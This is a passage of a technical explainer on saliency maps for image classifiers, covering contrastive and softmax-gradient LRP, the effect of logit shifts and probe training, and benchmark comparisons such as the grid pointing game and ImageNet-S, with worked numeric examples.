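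The paper also used the Hellinger distance to compare the paths that relevance takes through the trained and randomized networks. This distance is 0 for identical distributions of paths and 1 for distributions with no path in common. It rose as soon as the first layer was random and stayed near the value for fully random networks. The backward calculation had changed, but much of the change disappeared when the paths were added up at the pixels. A researcher could use the distance to detect the change, but a user who sees only the map could not.

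### Which rules still have the problem

The criticism applies fully to the z+ rule when every layer uses it, and therefore to Deep Taylor Decomposition and the basic form of Excitation Backprop. It also applies to the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Subtracting one class's map from another's can highlight the small differences between them, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the maps themselves have still converged.

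How well composite LRP distinguishes classes depends on the network. In VGG-16, it can separate a zebra from an elephant if they stand apart in the image, but it does not reliably show which parts of the zebra mattered. In ResNet-50, even the separation between animals is doubtful.

Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ-rule. It probably has the same problem as the z+ rule when γ is large in every layer, and it should converge less when γ is smaller. The z-rule, and the ε-rule with a small ε, avoid convergence but produce speckled maps.

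If a z+ map for "zebra" highlights the elephant's legs, the legs might be a shared feature, but the rule would probably have highlighted them for any class. Similarly, a confounding feature such as water may appear in a boat map only because it strongly activates the lower layers. A user can easily check this by making a map of the same photograph for an unrelated class, such as "toaster". If the water is just as bright there, the boat map gives no specific evidence that the network uses water to recognize boats.

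## Separating one class's evidence from another's

Comparing the saliency maps for "boat" and "toaster" by eye gives a rough idea of what is specific to boats. A contrastive map subtracts the evidence for other classes from the evidence for the chosen class, to explain why the chosen class scored higher.

To see which features this removes, suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant on grass. A stripe filter and a trunk filter each have an activation of 1, and a grass filter has an activation of 2. The last layer computes

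zebra logit = 3 × stripes + 2 × grass

elephant logit = 3 × trunk + 2 × grass

Both logits are 7. The table shows what each filter contributes.

| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Elephant | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Zebra minus elephant | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Grass makes the largest contribution to both the zebra and elephant logits, so it ranks highest in both maps. But it doesn't help distinguish the two classes, and the subtraction removes it.

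Now suppose that grass raises only the zebra logit, perhaps because the zebras in the training photographs stood on grass and the elephants didn't. The elephant's contributions are then (0, 3, 0), and the difference is (3, −3, 4). Grass stays in the map with the largest value. This is correct because the zebra logit exceeds the elephant logit by 4, and without the grass the two would be equal.

Contrasting two classes therefore removes the features they share and keeps spurious features that are specific to one class. This suits a user who wants to know why the classifier preferred one class to another, but it can mislead a user who wants to know whether the classifier relies on grass at all. When grass supports both animals, it supplies more than half of each logit, so the classifier might assign a zebra on a bare road to some third class. A map of zebra against elephant does not show this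 reliance on grass.

### Contrastive excitation backpropagation

Excitation Backprop follows the z+ rule. Zhang and colleagues made it contrastive by constructing an artificial opposite for each class. For example, the "non-elephant" unit has the elephant unit's weights with the signs reversed.

1. Divide the elephant unit's signal among the neurons of the last hidden layer.
2. Divide an equal signal from the non-elephant unit among the same neurons.
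3. Subtract the non-elephant result from the elephant result, and propagate the difference through the remaining layers.
4. Set negative values in the finished map to zero.

Nothing cancels at the last hidden layer, because a neuron's weight cannot be positive for both units and so no neuron receives a signal from both. Cancellation happens in lower layers, where the same neuron feeds some filters that count for an elephant and others that count against it. In the example, the grass filter has a positive weight for both animals, so the non-elephant unit sends it no signal and the grass stays at the last hidden layer. The method removes content that feeds evidence both for and against a class, but it does not necessarily remove everything two classes share.

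Contrast still worked well in the pointing game. On the difficult subsets of VOC and COCO, it raised the accuracy of VGG16 and GoogLeNet by 11 to 12 percentage points, from 60.4% to 72.3% for GoogLeNet on VOC. The result depended on normalization, which makes each neuron's shares add up to one. Without it, accuracy on that test fell to 41.6%, and rescaling the two finished maps before subtracting them raised it only to 58.1%. Contrast fails for the plain gradient because reversing the weights only reverses the gradient's sign, so the two maps of absolute values are identical and their difference is blank.

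Contrast also narrows the map to the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive maps gave wrong boxes for 57.0% of the images and the ordinary maps for 38.7%. The map for "sink" that peaked on the faucet was a contrastive map. COCO has no class for faucets or ski poles, so even subtracting the other classes' maps would probably have removed little of that evidence.

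### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues applied the idea to LRP, using the z+ rule above the pixel layer. They compute an ordinary map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, subtract the second from the first, and set negative values to zero. Both maps sum to the chosen class's logit, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

They define the opposite in two ways. The uniform version spreads the logit evenly over all the other classes. With N classes and a chosen class t with logit yₜ, the starting relevances are

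Rₜ = yₜ, and Rₛ = −yₜ / (N − 1) for every other class s

The negated-weight version reverses the signs of the chosen class's last-layer weights, as Zhang and colleagues did.

On photographs of zebras and elephants, VGG16's ordinary LRP maps highlighted both animals, whichever class was being explained. Both contrastive versions marked only the animal that matched the class, even in a picture with a herd of each. The uniform version's success is surprising, because when the target is zebra, the elephant class receives only 1/999 of the penalty. It probably works because z+ maps for different classes are nearly the same in this network. The average over the 999 other classes is then a good estimate of the common pattern, and subtracting it leaves the small part specific to zebras.

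Shared features may not cancel even when the totals are equal. Suppose the trunk filter's activation rises to 2, so the elephant logit is 10 and the zebra logit is still 7. With only these two classes, the uniform version distributes 7 units over the elephant's evidence in the ratio 6 to 4, which puts 4.2 on the trunk and 2.8 on the grass. This leaves 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 units of grass in the zebra map, although grass contributes exactly 4 to both logits. In the elephant map, the subtraction removes more grass than there was, and the last step sets the negative result to zero. So shared features may remain in the map of the class with the lower logit.

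Gu and colleagues found that the maps changed with the class on all the multi-object images they examined, but were not always meaningful. They suggest this could be because VGG16 was trained on one label per photograph, because its learning was incomplete, or because the data was biased. Similar classes still got similar maps. On GoogLeNet, the zeros added around the edges of each grid affected the maps so strongly that Gu and colleagues could not use them in their tests.

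### Softmax-gradient LRP

A uniform penalty treats an elephant in the photograph and an absent toaster alike. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida addressed this in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method, softmax-gradient LRP, takes its starting relevances from the derivative of the chosen class's probability pₜ with respect to each logit:

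Rₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ), and Rₛ = −pₜpₛ for every other class s

The penalties add up to the chosen class's relevance, as in the uniform version, but a class with a high probability now gets a large penalty. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives zebra and elephant a logit of 7 and a probability of 40% each, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 20%.

| Starting relevance | Zebra | Elephant | Other 998 classes together |
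|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP, uniform version | 7 | −0.007 | −6.993 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

The elephant receives two thirds of the penalty under softmax-gradient LRP and 0.1% under the uniform version. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the software rescales each map for display.

Iwana and colleagues used the zebra and elephant photographs from Gu and colleagues. They judged their maps to have cleaner outlines than those from contrastive LRP, with less background and less overlap between the animals. They also saw an advantage for the water ouzel, one of about 60 kinds of birds in ImageNet. In a picture labelled "spider web", their method removed almost the whole spider from the map. Spiders and webs appear together, so the network may well use the spider to recognize the web, and someone looking for that kind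 of shortcut would want the map to show the spider.

Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the object filled the image and when the object was only a minor part of the image. In one picture, the map for "chocolate sauce" failed because evidence for other classes overwhelmed it, and contrastive LRP had the same problem. All the LRP variants gave very sparse maps on Inception v3.

### What covering one patch can show

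Gu and colleagues tested their maps with an ablation test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they made a map for the correct class, found its highest point and replaced the 9 by 9 pixel patch around it with the average colors at that position across the dataset. The table gives the average drop in the class's activation, so a higher number means the patch mattered more.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
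|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Contrastive LRP, uniform version | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Every method found patches that mattered far more than random ones. Contrast improved LRP by 25% to 29% on AlexNet but only by 4% to 5% on VGG16, where Guided Backpropagation did best by a wide margin. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, so a high score on this test does not show that a method separates classes.

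The patch covers only about 0.16% of the image, so the test checks only the peak of the map. A map with the right peak could score well even if the rest of it were wrong. A map could also correctly highlight a large area of grass and score badly because no single patch of the grass matters much.

The test also doesn't measure what a contrastive map is meant to show. In the stripes, trunk and grass example, removing all the grass lowers the zebra logit by 4 and removing the stripes lowers it by 3, so the ordinary map, which ranks grass first, would score better on the test. But removing the grass leaves the zebra and elephant logits equal, while removing the stripes puts the elephant ahead. To test a contrastive map, we should measure the gap between the classes or the class's probability.

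Iwana and colleagues measured probability using VGG16 and square patches 1 to 9 pixels wide. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered the correct class's probability more than ordinary or contrastive LRP at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more than softmax-gradient LRP for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

They then made maps for the class with the second highest probability, which is often not the main object. Softmax-gradient LRP now did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind contrastive LRP. Covering the peak of the ordinary LRP map raised the probability of the class the map was supposed to explain, as covering a random patch did. The peak probably lay on the main object, so covering it weakened the leading class. This test gives much better evidence for contrast than the results for the correct class, because a map that only finds the main object fails it.

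Both teams also extended the pointing game from the highest point to all pixels above a threshold. Contrastive LRP did better than ordinary LRP at every threshold on AlexNet and VGG16, though Guided Backpropagation beat it at high thresholds on VGG16. Softmax-gradient LRP had the highest accuracy of the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when Iwana and colleagues kept less than 67% of the map, but softmax-gradient LRP was more accurate above that, so its weaker highlights fell outside the object less often.

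### Adding the same function to every logit

There is a deeper reason for comparing classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that two classifiers can agree on every probability for every photograph and still have different logit maps. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit. The softmax formula gives

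exp(yₜ + g) / Σₛ exp(yₛ + g) = exp(yₜ) / Σₛ exp(yₛ)

because the factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

We can use this to hide the grass in the version of the example where grass supports only the zebra, by subtracting 2 × grass from both logits. The table lists contributions in the order stripes, trunk, grass.

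| | Zebra | Elephant | Zebra minus elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 0) | (3, −3, 4) |
| After | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, −4) | (3, −3, 4) |

The classifier makes the same predictions as before and depends on grass just as much, but grass has disappeared from the zebra map and now counts as evidence against an elephant. A user who looked only at the zebra map would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't depend on grass, even though the difference between the classes has not changed.

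Contrastive LRP lacks this protection because the z+ rule discards negative contributions before the subtraction. With these two classes, the uniform version gives (3, −7, 4) before the change and (3, −3, 0) after it, so the grass disappears from the contrastive map as well.

Nobody deliberately adds such functions to ordinary classifiers, but training doesn't rule them out. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs around an image but very different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advise against using them to interpret classifiers. This goes too far for trained networks, whose logit maps tend to highlight pixels that matter. Their argument establishes that a logit map can be uninformative about a prediction,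 but not how often this happens.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look sensible. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits also roughly describe how likely an image is for a given class, and that the gradients therefore show what objects of that class look like. They trained several versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its logits describe the images better, another had a term that made them describe the images worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then removed the lowest-ranked pixels in each map and measured how much accuracy fell.

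The versions with the better description and the gradient penalty gave the best maps, and the one with the worse description gave the worst. The ranking held even when the maps from all these networks were used to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Maps from the two improved networks explained the ordinary network's behavior better than its own gradients did. That supports the hypothesis, but it should worry anyone looking for faults in one particular classifier, since a map can apparently do well by showing what the class generally looks like. Accuracy also fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the better description and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty.

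Using probabilities avoids the problem of a function common to all the class scores, but other problems remain. The training loss depends directly on the probability, and Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. When the classifier is almost certain, the gradient of the loss is also close to zero, so noise can dominate it.

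Some researchers recommend scoring ablation tests by probability or accuracy rather than by logits, but Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for their maps. The choice depends on whether the user wants to know what supports a class or what favors it over other classes.

### Class-contrastive gradients

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, turned this into a general recipe for gradient-based methods. For a chosen class t, they subtract a weighted average of the other classes' maps:

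Mₜ − Σₛ αₛMₛ, where αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

The sum runs over the other classes, and each weight αₛ is that class's probability among the classes that remain when t is left out. There is no need to compute 1,000 maps. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (∂yₜ/∂x − Σₛ αₛ ∂yₛ/∂x)

so one backward pass from the probability gives the same map, apart from an overall factor. The same holds for gradient times input and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. These are also the proportions that softmax-gradient LRP starts with, but the z+ rule then replaces the gradients, so shared features need not cancel in the same way.

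Wang and Wang compare this weighting with two simpler ones. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the strongest other class. The table shows all three for the example in which both animal classes use the grass feature. Each animal class again has a probability of 40%, and the other 998 classes respond to none of the three features.

| Zebra map | Stripes | Trunk | Grass |
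|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean contrast | 3 | −0.003 | 3.996 |
| Max contrast | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 3 | −2 | 1.33 |

Mean contrast barely changes the map. Wang and Wang found this on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 kinds of birds, where averaging over the other 199 classes left Grad-CAM maps nearly the same. Max contrast removes the grass entirely, but it makes the elephant map the exact negative of the zebra map and leaves out every other class. Weighted contrast keeps a third of the grass, which is reasonable because grass still helps to tell a zebra from the other 998 classes.

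In one of their photographs, the classifier mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving the albatross a probability of 22% and the fulmar 73%. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM scored as negative for "albatross" lowered the albatross's probability to 1%, and the remaining pixels supported the fulmar even more strongly. When they used the weighted contrastive map instead, the albatross's probability rose to 84%.

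They repeated this on photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they measured its probability as a share of the two classes' combined probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* later repeated the bird test with its own code. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 when Gaussian blur replaced the other pixels.

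| | Share in the whole image | Keep positive pixels: ordinary map | Keep positive pixels: contrastive map | Keep negative pixels: ordinary map | Keep negative pixels: contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, Wang and Wang | 71.0% | 75.2% | 84.5% | 44.0% | 24.8% |
| Second class, Wang and Wang | 29.0% | 40.6% | 77.6% | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Top class, repeat | 71.2% | 74.7% | 85.8% | 42.8% | 27.1% |
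| Second class, repeat | 28.8% | 46.1% | 75.9% | 40.2% | 19.9% |

The result is clearest for the second class. Keeping only the pixels that the ordinary map marked as evidence *against* that class should have lowered its share, but raised it from 29% to about 41%. With the contrastive map, the share moved in the right direction in both tests. The share is calculated from the two bird classes alone, so it can be high even when the classifier gives both a low probability for the blurred picture.

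Another test, on nine networks, changed every pixel slightly in the direction of the map's sign at that pixel. Following the ordinary gradient raised the logit, and following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. The repeat showed the same pattern. The weighted contrast is the gradient of the probability, so the result mainly confirms that it was computed correctly.

The review also found that the published limits on how much a pixel could change were wrong. Wang and Wang had used changes three times as large as the paper reported. The reviewers could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, presumably because the two teams displayed them differently.

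In one bird photograph, the reviewers' contrastive map for the top class heavily emphasized a few spots in the background. The reviewers suggest that the model may use pixels outside the bird. This is what we would expect from the example if a background feature favors one class, but the reviewers did not test it by covering those spots.

Wang and Wang found that logit maps locate objects better, while probability maps better show the contrast between classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the better choice depends on the method. Methods like Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients with logits. For the plain gradient and related methods, the better choice varied, although logits gave better localization.

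### How the training of the last layer changes the map

Many classifiers now consist of a large pretrained network, which developers leave unchanged, and a small final layer, called a probe, which they train for the task. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the probe adds a common function to every logit, so the predictions stay the same, but Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Probe* that this can change the saliency map. They built two probes that differed only in this way and made LRP maps for "bighorn" on a grid of photographs from different classes. The correct photograph received 65.7% of the positive relevance in one map and only 11.9% in the other.

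Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for all these probes. Binary cross-entropy can differ between them because it scores each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If grass raises the zebra and elephant logits on a photograph of a lawnmower, the loss increases for both classes, even though the difference between their logits is unchanged. Gairola and colleagues therefore expected binary cross-entropy to favor features specific to one class.

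Both kinds of probe were trained on the same unchanged ResNet-50 networks, and the measure is the average share of positive relevance that falls on the correct photograph. The rows differ in how the network was pretrained. CLIP learns from images paired with text, and the other three learn from images without labels.

| Pretraining | LRP, cross-entropy | LRP, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
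| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Integrated Gradients also improved, as did three methods for vision transformers, by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points. The transformers' accuracy changed by at most about one point. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute the result for gradient times input to shattered gradients.

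Using two or three layers in the probe made localization on ImageNet worse with ordinary layers but better with B-cos layers, a design that encourages weights to line up with their inputs. With Integrated Gradients on the DINO network, going from one ordinary layer to three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the share on the correct photograph from 70% to 89%.

These results concern features shared between classes much more than spurious ones. If only zebra photographs contain grass, binary cross-entropy rewards using grass just as cross-entropy does. The grid score would not reveal this reliance on grass, because the grass is in the same photograph as the zebra.

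The two equivalent probes show that a poor LRP map can result from an arbitrary choice in the last layer, without any fault in the classifier's predictions. Retraining the probe produces a different classifier, which an auditor of the original may not want. Subtracting one class's logit from another's before computing a gradient map requires no retraining and gives the same map for both probes.

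## How the two families score on natural images

LRP scores higher than the plain gradient in most comparisons on photographs. Grad-CAM, which is also gradient-based, matches or beats LRP in several tests of whether a map locates the object. The ranking depends on what the test measures, the layer at which each method stops, and the LRP rule.

### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues ran an early large comparison using region perturbation, their version of the ablation test. They took 5,040 photographs each from ILSVRC2012 (a version of ImageNet), SUN397 and MIT Places. The last two collections contain scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, instead of single objects. A network trained on ImageNet classified the first collection, and a network trained on MIT Places classified the other two.

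If xᵏ is the image after noise has replaced the k highest-ranked blocks and f is the score of the predicted class, the result for one photograph is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)), for k = 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Samek and colleagues averaged it over all the photographs and over ten repeats with new noise.

Suppose a photograph scores 10, of which a block of stripes contributes 4 points and a block of grass contributes 2. Removing the stripes first gives scores of 10, 6 and 4, so the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 6)/3 = 3.3. Removing the grass first gives scores of 10, 8 and 4, so the AOPC is 2.7. The final image is the same, so the difference comes only from the order of removal.

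LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by DeconvNet and then the plain gradient. LRP's ε-rule did slightly better than its αβ-rule, and Samek and colleagues had not tuned either rule. The differences from random order were much smaller on the two scene collections than on ImageNet. Cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so randomly chosen blocks often contain some of it.

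On SUN397, the plain gradient did worse than random order. With the same network, it did better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first blocks. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs lie outside the range of images the network learned from, where its gradients mean little.

These results show that signed contributions scored better than unsigned slopes, not that LRP beats gradient-based methods in general. Samek and colleagues ranked blocks by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, so covering a high-ranked block, such as one with an elephant's trunk, can raise the zebra score. LRP keeps the sign and ranks the trunk last. One of the two ε-rules they tested used ε = 0.01, which should give nearly the same map as gradient times input.

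Samek and colleagues also used image file size to measure how simple the maps were. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 177 KB for the plain gradient, 164 KB for DeconvNet and 154 KB for LRP. Less noisy maps tend to have smaller files and are easier to read, but file size doesn't measure accuracy, since a blank map would have the smallest file.

Finally, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the AOPC of its maps rose and fell with its accuracy during training. A high AOPC can therefore come from a good classifier as well as from a good saliency method, so only scores from the same network are comparable.

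### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game leaves the photographs undamaged and needs no boxes. A tester joins n × n photographs of different classes into one large picture, makes a map for one of the classes, and calculates how much of the positive attribution falls on the right photograph:

Lᵢ = positive attribution in photograph i / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1/n², which is 25% for a 2 by 2 grid and 11% for a 3 by 3 grid. Despite the test's name, the score is not based on the map's highest point.

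Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used 2 by 2 grids to compare methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. Their longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP and deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and made 2,000 maps per method.

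When the maps extended to the pixels, every gradient-based method tested scored close to chance, while LRP scored high. But speckle can produce a chance score even if the net attribution falls on the right photograph. Suppose the pixels of the zebra photograph contribute +50 and −44 to the zebra logit, and the pixels of each of the other three contribute +50 and −50. All of the net contribution comes from the zebra photograph, but its share of the positive attribution is 50/200, or 25%. The z+ rule produces no negative values, so this cancellation can't occur.

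Rao and colleagues checked for such hidden information by blurring the signed maps before measuring them. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with a blurring window 257 pixels wide did better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The window is wider than each photograph in the grid, which is 224 pixels wide, so the blurred map can pick out the right photograph but not a part of an animal.

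Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18 or on VGG19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues explain that batch normalization centers activations on zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary and moves much of the evidence into the biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

### When another photograph really does raise the score

A grid can contain two breeds of dog. The network adds up evidence from the whole grid, so fur in the lower right photograph may raise the logit of the breed in the upper left. A faithful map would then mark both dogs, and the grid pointing game would count the second dog as an error. Using only confident predictions does not prevent this, because one breed's logit can be well above the other's even when the two share a lot of evidence.

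Rao and colleagues found that many of the worst maps from gradient times input and Grad-CAM at the last layer marked features in another photograph that fitted the class. Such a map does not show whether the method failed or the network used those features.

Rao and colleagues changed the network so that they knew what the score could depend on. In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") setting, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classification layers. The logit for a class depends only on the photograph of that class, so any attribution to the other photographs is certainly wrong. An ablation test cannot provide this certainty, because a patch of gray or noise can still affect the classifier through its shape and position.

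DiPart is a less artificial version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the classification layers are separate. A filter near the edge of one photograph can then respond to a strip of its neighbor, so the score may depend slightly on other photographs. Most methods scored similarly in both settings.

In both settings, objects of the same class appear in the upper left and lower right. A method that marks everything typical of the class will mark both objects, although only one can affect the logit.

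Grad-CAM can highlight an object that had no influence on the output because it averages the gradients over the whole grid. If a dog filter is equally active on two dogs but only one influenced the output, half of the filter's attribution falls on the other dog. LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, avoids this error by multiplying activations by gradients cell by cell.

The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP all scored close to 100% on DiFull. The gradients for the other photographs are zero because those photographs have no path to the logit. Guided Backpropagation scores well even though its maps hardly change with the class, so DiFull is an easy test for methods that pass a signal back to the pixels. DiFull also does not measure whether the attribution within the right photograph is correct. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a high score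 as necessary but not sufficient.

LRP's result also depends on how the network computes its output. Suppose a score equals q, but the network computes it as u − v, where u = p + q and v = p. Changing p does not affect the score. If p and q are both 1, u contributes 2 and v contributes −1. The z+ rule gives the whole score of 1 to u, which passes half of it to p. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network can make LRP assign high relevance to pixels that do not affect the output. Ordinary training would not produce such exact cancellation, but smaller versions of the problem could occur in any network with negative weights.

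### Comparing methods at the same layer

Because Grad-CAM normally stops at the last convolutional layer, Rao and colleagues argue that it has an easier task than methods that explain the whole network. To compare the methods fairly, they split the network into two functions:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

They treat f_pre as image preprocessing and apply every method only to f_explain. Moving the split from the pixels to the last convolutional layer leaves less of the network to explain.

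At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game. At the input pixels, Grad-CAM highlighted edges everywhere, and its median score on VGG19 was below chance. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in seven networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily with depth, Grad-CAM scored poorly except near the last layer, and LRP scored high throughout.

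In a ResNet, the agreement at the last layer mostly follows from how the methods are calculated. The gradient there is constant across the grid, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing and its weighted sum of feature maps equals activation times gradient. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result because the remaining layer is linear. The plain gradient leaves out the activation, so it has the same value at every position and scores exactly at chance. The agreement on VGG19 is more informative because several nonlinear layers follow its last convolution.

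Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over other gradient-based methods therefore comes from stopping at a late layer instead of continuing back to the pixels. A user who wants only a coarse location can compute gradient times input at the same layer, which avoids Grad-CAM's error on DiFull. But neither map shows which pixels produced the activations in that layer.

### Which LRP rules do well on grids

LRP's high scores came from a composite that used the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. Rao and colleagues then replaced the z+ rule with the γ-rule and tried values of γ from 0 to 0.25. LRP located the right photograph poorly at the pixels when γ was 0.01 or below, but did well on both VGG19 and ResNet-152 with larger values.

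Rao and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the relevance values. At the last convolutional layer, the ε-rule works about as well as gradient times input, giving mostly positive relevance to the correct photograph and negative relevance to the others. If the layers below pass relevance only through positive contributions, the relevance keeps these signs down to the pixels, so the score there is largely the score of the last layer.

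This fits the earlier finding that composite LRP can brighten or darken a whole region for a class but hardly changes the details within it. The grid pointing game rewards maps that brighten the correct photograph, but it doesn't test the details because every pixel of that photograph counts equally. A zebra map that marked the grass would score as well as one that marked the stripes.

The result on ResNet-152 makes it more plausible that composite LRP can separate objects in ResNets, but these objects are far apart. The grid is 448 by 448 pixels, so the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells instead of the usual 7 by 7, and relevance has to spread further to reach another photograph. How the last layer is trained also matters, since Gairola and colleagues found average LRP scores as low as 19% on similar grids. Gu and colleagues had improved LRP by subtracting the evidence for other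 classes, but Rao and colleagues did not do this.

### ImageNet-S

*Playing the Network Backward* compares more recent methods on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with the object outlined pixel by pixel. The test set has 565 photographs from 50 classes. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers used 50 other photographs to choose one setting that located objects well and another that did well in ablation tests.

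The table gives results for the settings chosen for location. "Share inside" is the share of the map's attribution inside the outline. "Top 1,000" is the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels inside the outline. The last column is the average logit while the test replaces the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels with the average color, so lower is better.

| Network | Method | Share inside | Pointing game | Top 1,000 | Logit during ablation |
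|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 52.2% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 10.96 |
| | SmoothGrad | 53.3% | 78.2% | 72.3% | 9.24 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 55.0% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 11.89 |
| | Grad-CAM | 55.7% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 12.47 |
| | LRP, ε-rule | 61.3% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 8.61 |
| | LRP, γ-rule | 60.1% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 10.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 48.1% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 5.91 |
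| | SmoothGrad | 54.9% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 5.17 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 63.5% | 60.0% | 5.83 |
| | Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 6.15 |
| | LRP, ε-rule | 60.3% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 5.14 |
| | LRP, γ-rule | 71.1% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 4.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain gradient | 41.1% | 36.1% | 38.6% | 8.08 |
| | SmoothGrad | 51.7% | 70.6% | 67.5% | 7.02 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 45.8% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 7.93 |
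| | LRP, ε-rule | 59.2% | 83.4% | 74.6% | 6.88 |
| | LRP, γ-rule | 64.4% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 6.64 |
| | AttnLRP | 64.4% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 6.43 |

On the transformer ViT-B/16, all three LRP methods beat the gradient-based methods in the table on every measure. The γ-rule and AttnLRP score almost the same, with AttnLRP slightly ahead in the ablation test. They also take only about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for SmoothGrad.

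On ResNet-50, the best method depends on the measure. The γ-rule has the largest share of attribution inside the outline and the best ablation score, while Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on the highest points. LayerCAM is within two percentage points of Grad-CAM on all three measures of location. The difference between Grad-CAM and the γ-rule in the pointing game is small and could be due to chance.

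Settings chosen on 50 photographs can also be poor. On VGG-16, the γ-rule setting chosen for ablation tests reached 79.3% in the pointing game, ten points more than the setting chosen for location, and also had the better ablation score, 7.89. The γ-rule's low scores on VGG-16 in the table are therefore partly due to an unlucky selection.

On all three networks, the search yielded a smaller γ for ablation tests than for location. The values were 0.1 for ablation and 2 for location on ViT-B/16, and 0.5 and 2 on ResNet-50. The negative contributions that a smaller γ keeps may affect the network's score even though they make the map less concentrated on the object.

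These measures all use absolute values, so in a map for the zebra class, strong negative relevance on an elephant counts as attribution outside the zebra, and the ablation test may remove the elephant first. Both effects put methods that keep negative evidence at a disadvantage that they did not have in the tests by Samek and colleagues or in the grid pointing game.

Like ImageNet, ImageNet-S is a weak test of class discrimination. The researchers also tested ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC 2012, where photographs often contain several classes. The best share inside the outline was 46%. Some of the drop from ImageNet-S may be due to smaller objects, because a uniform map would score the object's share of the image.

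### How coarse maps gain points

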